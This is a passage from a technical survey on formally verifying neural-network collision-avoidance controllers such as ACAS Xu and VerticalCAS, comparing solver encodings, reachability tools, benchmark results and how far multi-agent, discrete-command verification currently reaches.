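If all aircraft run the same networks and have the same dynamics, swapping two of them changes only their labels. A state in which aircraft A turns strong left and B turns weak right is then equivalent to the one with the roles reversed, provided their positions, headings and speeds are swapped too. A verifier that uses this symmetry needs to count only how many aircraft follow each advisory.

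| Aircraft | Joint modes | Joint modes when labels don't matter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 15 |
| 3 | 125 | 35 |
| 4 | 625 | 70 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 1,001 |

The last column grows only as a polynomial, but the actual saving may be much smaller than this suggests. The verifier saves work only if it encounters both a set of states and its relabelled version, which may never happen if each aircraft starts in its own part of the sky. For *n* agents, the saving is at most a factor of *n*!, the number of ways to order them. In the earlier three-aircraft example, treating the two intruders as interchangeable would halve the 4 × 10¹⁰ starting combinations and reduce the estimated computation time from 6,500 years to 3,250.

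Translation and rotation are also symmetries, which the ACAS Xu analyses already use by working with relative positions. Mirror symmetry is less reliable. Ivanov and colleagues used the right-turn controller for left turns by reflecting its inputs and reversing its steering, but they still had to verify left and right turns separately because the complete controller, including the mode predictor, might not be symmetric. Similarly, a proof for an intruder on the left does not automatically cover one on the right, even if the ACAS Xu networks behave almost symmetrically.

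Li and colleagues mention methods by Sibai and others that combine symmetry with caching and could be added to Verse. Verse could then reuse a stored set when a new one differs from it only by a shift, a rotation or an exchange of agents.

A parameterised proof covers any number of agents. For vehicles in a line, it can work by induction. Suppose the first vehicle always stays within a set *S* of behaviours, and any vehicle that follows one within *S* also stays within *S* and keeps a safe distance. Then the whole line is safe, however many vehicles it has.

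The hard part is finding a set that doesn't have to grow from one vehicle to the next. In Verse's analysis of braking vehicles, the guaranteed separation fell by about 3.4 metres with each additional vehicle, so the sets it computed would not support the induction. Theorem provers are another option. Li and colleagues point to KeYmaera X, whose logic can describe scenarios with many agents, but they note that such tools require considerable expertise.

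### Leaving the branches to a solver

A verifier can also describe all the branches in a single mathematical problem and let a solver search them. The usual format is a mixed-integer linear program, which consists of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU node with input *x* between *l* and *u*, output *y* and a variable *δ* that is either 0 or 1, the inequalities are:

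- *y* ≥ 0 and *y* ≥ *x*
- *y* ≤ *uδ*
- *y* ≤ *x* − *l*(1 − *δ*)

The constraints force *y* to equal *x* when *δ* is 1 and to equal zero when *δ* is 0. Similar variables can express which command has the best score. Each solution to the program represents a run that ends in an unsafe state, so the system is safe if the program has no solution.

*Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of encoding such problems, using a version of VerticalCAS with nine small networks, one for each previous advisory. The pilot may respond to an advisory with any of three accelerations, so there are three possible successors per second. The single encoding puts all the pilot's choices into one program. The compositional encoding creates a separate program for every sequence of choices, or 3^*k* programs for *k* steps.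 Both leave the choice of advisory to the solver.

The table gives the times in seconds for an aircraft that initially descends at 19.5 feet per second. This case is safe at every step, so the solver has to rule out every sequence.

| Steps | Separate programs | Single encoding | Compositional, one at a time | Compositional, eight in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 9 | 4.4 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
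| 3 | 27 | 23 | 26 | 11 |
| 4 | 81 | over 7,200 | 110 | 40 |
| 5 | 243 | over 7,200 | 434 | 146 |
| 6 | 729 | over 7,200 | 2,174 | 797 |

The single encoding was fastest for one step but timed out from the fourth step onward because the search for a solution became too hard, even though the encoding grew by only about 3,800 constraints per step. The compositional encoding made the individual searches manageable, but its total time still rose about four- to fivefold with each step. Running eight programs in parallel made this encoding about 2.7 times as fast at six steps.

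The compositional encoding was especially fast at finding failures. For an initial descent rate of 28.5 feet per second, the single encoding took 751 seconds to find a violation at the fifth step. The compositional encoding took 2.2 seconds, because the first program checked had a solution.

These proofs cover only three accelerations, whereas the original model allows a continuous range. They also cover only the first six seconds of an encounter in which the aircraft lose horizontal separation after 25 seconds. Checking all 25 seconds would require 3²⁵, or about 850 billion, programs. The longer journal version, *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2021), describes a more efficient encoding of this aircraft scenario, so the 2020 times don't represent the latest version of the tool.

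The experiment has only one neural agent, but the encodings would scale differently with a second. A single program adds constraints for each agent's network and doesn't list the joint modes, so its size grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. In the compositional encoding, two pilots with three accelerations each would produce 9^*k* programs for *k* steps, or 531,441 for six steps. The single program avoids this growth in size, but the solver may still have to search exponentially many combinations.

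### Temporal logic and agents with memory

Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, applied solver encodings to several learned agents at once. These agents can have recurrent networks, which carry numbers from one decision to the next. Unlike the previous advisory in ACAS Xu, this memory is continuous, so it is part of the state rather than a finite list of modes.

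The requirements are written in linear temporal logic, which adds words such as "next", "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary conditions. "The pole always stays upright" is a safety requirement. "The agent eventually reaches a landmark and remains there" combines "eventually" and "always". A requirement may apply to a fixed number of steps or to unlimited time.

For a fixed number of steps, the method first propagates bounds from step to step. These bounds are fast to compute, but memory can make them very loose. In one example, a small recurrent network outputs zero at every step, while simple interval bounds allow values up to 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three. If the bounds are inconclusive, the method builds a mixed-integer program for all the steps. It then uses the bounds to identify nodes that are always zero or always positive, which leaves the solver with fewer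 choices.

For unlimited time, the verification problem is undecidable, so the method may return "unknown". It has two main ways to reach a definite answer beyond the steps it has examined:

- A lasso is a run that returns to an earlier state, including its memory, and can therefore repeat forever. If it never reaches the goal, it disproves "eventually".
- An inductive invariant is a set that contains all the initial states and that the system cannot leave. If every state in it is safe, the system is always safe.

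The point on a line illustrates both. With a period of 0.2, a point at 0.4 moves right to 0.6 and then left back to 0.4. This lasso disproves the claim that every point eventually reaches 0.9. If the point starts anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9, it lies between 0.3 and 0.7 after one step. The next step adds no new points, so the states found so far form an invariant, which proves that the point never leaves the range from 0.2 to 0.9.

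Hosseini and colleagues found such invariants for CartPole, where the network can only push the cart left or right. They proved that one network with two recurrent layers of 16 nodes keeps the pole balanced indefinitely, and each proof took less than 12 seconds. Another network with a single layer of 16 nodes violated every requirement they tested. They replaced the sines and cosines in the CartPole physics with piecewise-linear approximations, so the results apply to the approximated system.

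They measured speed on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft with four commands. The requirement limits the craft's tilt after a given number of steps.

| Steps | Previous best method, seconds | New method, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8 to 6.7 | 0.1 or less |
| 4 | 49 to 60 | 33 to 39 |
| 7 | 148 to 186 | 99 to 108 |
| 10 | 1,392 to 2,241 | 396 to 553 |

The paper describes the improvement as about an order of magnitude, which holds for the first two steps, where the bounds alone are enough to answer the question. From the fourth step onward, the new method was 1.3 to 4 times as fast as the previous best one.

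The multi-agent test has two or four agents on a plane, each with its own recurrent network and five commands: left, right, up, down and stay. The verifier checks whether the first agent keeps returning to a landmark, or reaches one and remains there. Four agents have 625 joint commands, so nine decisions allow about 1.5 × 10²⁵ sequences. The solver handled time bounds of up to nine steps without the verifier listing these sequences.

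This is direct evidence that a verifier can analyse several learned agents with discrete commands together. But even with this encoding, verification time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. The networks were also small, with two recurrent layers of eight nodes each, compared with 300 nodes in an ACAS Xu network. Although the agents' task includes avoiding each other, neither requirement covers collisions, and the model has no states between steps.

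## What can the present tools verify?

ARCH-COMP is an annual comparison in which research groups run their verification tools on the same problems, using the same server. In the 2025 round for neural controllers, groups tried five tools on 12 benchmarks (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025, *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*). The 2026 round kept the same benchmarks but had four tools, since NNV did not take part (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*).

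The tools use different shapes and approximations:

- CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved boundaries.
- CROWN-Reach uses linear bounds for the network and Taylor models for the plant. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that contains its error.
- immrax uses intervals and polytopes.
- JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes, a simple kind of symmetric polytope, for the network.
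- NNV uses star sets.

### The one benchmark with a list of commands

In 11 of the 12 benchmarks, the network outputs continuous quantities such as forces or accelerations. This includes ARCH-COMP's version of CartPole, where the network's output scales the cart's acceleration instead of choosing between left and right. Only VerticalCAS has a controller that chooses from a list of commands.

Nine benchmarks contain a single vehicle or mechanism. Each of the other three contains a pair of vehicles (cars, aircraft or spacecraft), but the network controls only one of them, so no benchmark has a joint mode made up of two networks' choices.

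The VerticalCAS benchmark uses nine networks with 100 hidden nodes each. The intruder flies level, 129 to 133 feet below the ownship, which is descending at one of four exact rates. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten one-second steps.

As in Akintunde and colleagues' tests, the pilot can usually choose among three accelerations, so ten steps allow up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 sequences, and the full requirement covers all of them. For tools that can't handle so many choices efficiently, the benchmark offers two simpler versions. The pilot always picks the middle acceleration in one version, and the acceleration that brings the ownship closer to the intruder in the other, called "worst".

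For each case, all the tools that attempted it reached the same verdict. Times are in seconds and date from 2026, except NNV's, which date from 2025.

| Acceleration | Descent, feet per second | Verdict | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 19.5 | Safe | 0.215 | 0.281 | 0.022 | 5.445 |
| Middle | 22.5 | Safe | 0.129 | 0.386 | 0.001 | 3.619 |
| Middle | 25.5 | Unsafe | 0.065 | 0.030 | 0.0003 | 3.592 |
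| Middle | 28.5 | Unsafe | 0.064 | 0.034 | 0.0003 | 3.603 |
| Worst | 19.5 | Safe | 0.118 | 0.269 | No result | 3.618 |
| Worst | 22.5 | Unsafe | 0.061 | 0.204 | No result | 3.502 |
| Worst | 25.5 | Unsafe | 0.042 | 0.030 | No result | 3.462 |
| Worst | 28.5 | Unsafe | 0.032 | 0.040 | No result | 3.387 |

immrax reported no result for VerticalCAS. CORA and JuliaReach have no built-in support for several networks in discrete time, so their developers wrote special algorithms for this benchmark. CROWN-Reach bounds the nine scores at each step and checks that only one advisory is possible. The 2025 report doesn't explain how NNV handled the switching.

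CROWN-Reach's check means that its three safety proofs never branch. The starting sets are so small that each one receives a single advisory at every step. The benchmark does test whether a tool can switch between networks, but these results don't show how well the tools handle a growing tree of branches.

The "unsafe" verdicts also apply to the full requirement, because each one comes from a sequence of accelerations that the pilot is allowed to choose. They settle three of the four descent rates. The "safe" verdicts don't carry over, because even the "worst" rule covers only one sequence from each starting state, and the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer now may trigger an advisory that separates them later. For a descent of 19.5 feet per second, Akintunde and colleagues had already covered every sequence for the first six seconds in what appears to be the same scenario, which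 leaves the last four seconds unverified.

We can learn little about the networks from these failures. The benchmark limits upward acceleration to a third of gravity, or about 10.7 feet per second squared. If the ownship is descending at 28.5 feet per second and accelerates upward at this limit immediately, it still sinks 23.1 feet in the first second and 12.4 in the second. That leaves at most 97.5 feet of separation, so no advisory could have met the requirement. At 25.5 feet per second, the same is true of the closest starting positions. None of these failures is a near mid-air collision, because the aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation.

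The continuous benchmarks are harder for the tools. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, CORA needed 33 seconds and CROWN-Reach needed 3,466 seconds, while JuliaReach returned "unknown". CartPole makes 50 decisions per second for ten seconds, and CORA could verify it only with each starting range shrunk to 40% of its width. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that such frequent decisions make the computed sets looser. No tool solved the spacecraft-docking benchmark. The verdicts hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, although JuliaReach's time on one double-pendulum case fell from 40 minutes to 14.

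### Ten closed-loop ACAS Xu encounters

The earlier study by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues proposed ten closed-loop tests for ACAS Xu, which ARCH-COMP doesn't include. Both aircraft fly at the same altitude, so the tests again use only five of the 45 networks. The designers chose positions, speeds and headings to put the aircraft on a collision course.

| Intruder's starting position | Distance, feet | Ownship speed, feet per second | Intruder speed, feet per second |
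|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 43,736 | 954.6 | 1,050 |
| Behind | 43,736 | 462.6 | 900 |
| Behind right | 43,736 | 100 | 200 |
| Behind left | 43,736 | 204.9 | 600 |
| Ahead left | 43,736 | 362.3 | 300 |
| Right | 43,736 | 609.3 | 750 |
| Ahead right | 87,472 | 1,145.9 | 1,145 |
| Ahead right | 43,736 | 636.2 | 450 |
| Ahead, same direction | 43,736 | 497.4 | 60 |
| Ahead, opposite direction | 120,000 | 600 | 600 |

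In nine of the encounters, the aircraft fly in roughly the same direction, because air traffic rules normally put opposing traffic at different altitudes. The intruder always flies straight.

NNV and nnenum both proved all ten encounters safe. NNV took 39 hours on average, and nnenum took 172 seconds. The ownship turns away from an intruder that approaches from the side, and usually turns right when the two aircraft fly along the same line.

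To handle the switching, the researchers had NNV record which advisory belongs to which set. Without this record, the tool would have to combine every set with every advisory found at that step. In their example, where each set allows two advisories, ten steps produce 781,250 sets without the record and 512 with it. Even with the record, the number of sets doubles at every step, because the record removes only the false combinations and leaves the real branching.

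Each proof covers a rectangle of ownship positions 10,000 feet wide and 400 feet long, but only one exact speed and heading for each aircraft. The control period is two seconds, so the proofs don't directly apply to the original system, whose controller decides every second.

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues contrast their complete proofs for side encounters with the roughly 75% that Clavière and colleagues achieved. The comparison favours star sets, but the problems differ. Clavière and colleagues started with the intruder only 8,000 feet away and covered a full range of headings at each position. In Manzanas Lopez and colleagues' ten encounters, the aircraft start at least 43,736 feet apart, so the ownship has much more time to turn. Bak and Tran's collisions involve other speeds, so they don't contradict these proofs.

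### Sheikhi and Bak's benchmark proposal

*Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) proposed eight tests that build up to the full problem. The aircraft begin 60,760 to 63,160 feet apart, at the edge of the system's range. The first three tests vary the intruder's position, the two speeds and the intruder's heading, one per test. The last test varies all of these together.

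The researchers ran a million simulations of each test with an intruder flying straight. In the table, "changing altitude" means the aircraft lose vertical separation only after more than 25 seconds.

| Test | What varies | Collisions per million, same altitude | Collisions per million, changing altitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Position | 2,333 | 0 |
| T2 | Both speeds | 5,963 | 0 |
| T3 | Intruder's heading | 2,258 | 0 |
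| T4 | Position and heading | 687 | 3 |
| T5 | Position and intruder's speed | 258 | 5 |
| T6 | Both speeds and heading | 22 | 0 |
| T7 | Position and both speeds | 4 | 0 |
| T8 | All of these | 8 | 0 |

At the same altitude, every test contains collisions, so no sound tool could prove any of them safe as a whole. With changing altitude, T8 is still unsafe even though its own million simulations found no collision, because it includes every starting state in T4, some of which lead to collisions. A useful verification result would therefore have to separate the safe starting states from the unsafe ones. Sheikhi and Bak judged that the tools of 2023 could not complete the full analysis of T8.

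The proposal also includes harder variants. Sensors may be wrong by 100 feet, a command may take effect up to 0.25 seconds late, and a weak turn may be anywhere from 1.3 to 1.7 degrees per second. The intruder may also turn, and a detailed F-16 model with 16 variables per aircraft can replace the simple equations of motion.

When the intruder in T8 held a constant turn, the simulations produced between 411 and 599 collisions per million, compared with eight when it flew straight. Most of the proofs for ACAS Xu assume that the intruder flies straight, so they leave out these more dangerous encounters. The simulations don't cover an intruder with its own collision-avoidance network, which would turn in response to the ownship.

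Later tools appear to have no published results on either the ten encounters or the eight tests. The ACAS Xu networks are still used for single evaluations. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) has 186 questions about them, each concerning one decision.

### Faster reachability for continuous outputs

Some of the fastest recent tools, such as Shen and Chou's DiffReach, use graphics processors to compute many reachable sets in parallel. Ordinary Taylor models gain many terms as the number of state variables rises. DiffReach restricts each model to a linear part, sometimes with limited curvature, plus an error interval. All sets then have the same format, so the processor can handle them in one batch.

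In one test, DiffReach computed ten steps from 128 starting sets about 100 times as fast as an existing tool, but its bounds were slightly looser. Its largest case was a swarm of six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables. Computing 100 steps, or two seconds of flight, took 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor. The computed position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those from 100,000 simulated samples.

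Verification is harder over longer horizons. In tests that ran a neural controller for up to five times as long as in the main experiments, 42% of the computed sets became infinitely large. Splitting the starting sets reduced the share to 24%.

DiffReach holds each control input constant for one period, as the sampled loop in this field does. But its controllers output continuous values, and Shen and Chou report no case in which a network chooses a command from a list. The alpha-beta-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues describes a similar method for discrete time. The method bounds one step of the whole closed loop, uses the result as the next starting set and repeats.

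### Why these methods can't simply follow a switch

DiffReach encloses the control input between two parallel linear functions of the state. If the controller is continuous, splitting the set of states into small enough pieces brings these functions as close together as needed.

A switch prevents this. The point on a line moves right with velocity 1 below 0.5 and left with velocity −1 from 0.5 upward. Because the velocity jumps from 1 to −1 at 0.5, two parallel lines that enclose both values must be at least 2 apart. Splitting the range helps everywhere else, but the lines for the piece that contains 0.5 stay at least 2 apart, however small that piece is.

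The enclosure can still be useful. If *x* is between 0.2 and 0.9, the velocity *u* satisfies

−5(*x* − 0.5) − 1 ≤ *u* ≤ −5(*x* − 0.5) + 1.

With a control period of 0.2, the next position is *x* + 0.2*u*. Substituting the bounds cancels *x* and gives a range from 0.3 to 0.7, the same range as cutting the set at the boundary. The enclosure also allows the point to stand still, which the controller can't do, but this is harmless here.

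In collision avoidance, the commands in between can be dangerous, because a set that covers both a left and a right turn also covers flying straight. This would matter in the ACAS Xu encounter where the ownship catches up with an intruder flying at 60 feet per second. The ownship turns left if it starts more than about 2,000 feet left of the intruder's line, and turns right otherwise.

immrax has another difficulty because it assumes that the network acts continuously instead of once per period. Even for a continuous output this can change the verdict. The other tools proved the single-pendulum benchmark safe, but immrax found a violation. With a switch, the motion may not even be well defined. If the point on a line could change direction at any moment, it would reach 0.5 and have to switch back and forth infinitely often.

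Discrete commands are also a problem for methods that rely on gradients. DiffReach uses gradients to tighten its sets and to train controllers whose reachable sets stay small. When a controller picks a command from a list, small changes in the scores don't change the command except at a boundary, where it jumps. The command's gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and can't guide the training.

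A verifier could still use DiffReach to compute the motion within each branch, where the command is fixed and the flow is smooth. A separate program would have to find the possible commands and create the branches. The graphics processor could then propagate thousands of branches together, but as with other parallel methods, this would reduce the computing time per branch without slowing the growth in the number of branches.

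Another option is to change the controller. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) studies controllers that divide their inputs into finitely many regions and can be written exactly as Boolean circuits. As with Bak and Tran's rounded system, the verifier then avoids much of the work of bounding a network over continuous sets. If the closed-loop analysis fails, the method uses the failure to compute a local repair to the circuit.

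### Largest reported cases

In the table below, "none found" marks a gap in the published results.

| Method | Kind of output | Agents | Horizon | Largest reported case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA, CROWN-Reach, NNV | Nine advisories | Two aircraft, one controlled | 10 seconds | VerticalCAS, with a 4-foot range of altitudes and fixed pilot behaviour |
| JuliaReach | Nine advisories | Two aircraft, one controlled | 10 seconds | The same, for the middle acceleration only |
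| immrax | Continuous | One robot | 6 seconds | Navigation around an obstacle; none found for discrete commands |
| NNV and nnenum, by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | Five advisories | Two aircraft, one controlled | Not stated | Ten ACAS Xu encounters, each with a 10,000-by-400-foot starting area |
| Boxes with merging, by Clavière and colleagues | Five advisories | Two aircraft, one controlled | 20 seconds | 90.3% of starting states at one pair of speeds |
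| Cell method, by Julian and Kochenderfer | Five advisories | Two aircraft, one controlled | Unlimited | HorizontalCAS at one pair of speeds, 74.1 million cells |
| Backward search, by Bak and Tran | Five advisories | Two aircraft, one controlled | No fixed limit | Rounded ACAS Xu, with ownship speeds from 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second |
| Existing safety proof, by Teuber and colleagues | Nine advisories | Two aircraft, one controlled | Unlimited | VerticalCAS with a level intruder, two of eight cases proved |
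| Verse with nnenum, by Puthumanaillam and colleagues | Five advisories | Two aircraft, one controlled | 100 seconds | ACAS Xu from a 2,000-foot line, with a statistical guarantee |
| Solver encoding, by Hosseini and colleagues | Five commands | Four agents, all controlled | 9 steps | Small recurrent networks, without a collision requirement |
| DiffReach, by Shen and Chou | Continuous | Six coupled quadrotors | 2 seconds | 72 state variables; none found for discrete commands |
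| Any method, on T8 by Sheikhi and Bak | Five advisories | Two aircraft, one controlled | None found | None found |
| Any method, with ACAS Xu networks on both aircraft | Five advisories each | Two aircraft, both controlled | None found | None found |
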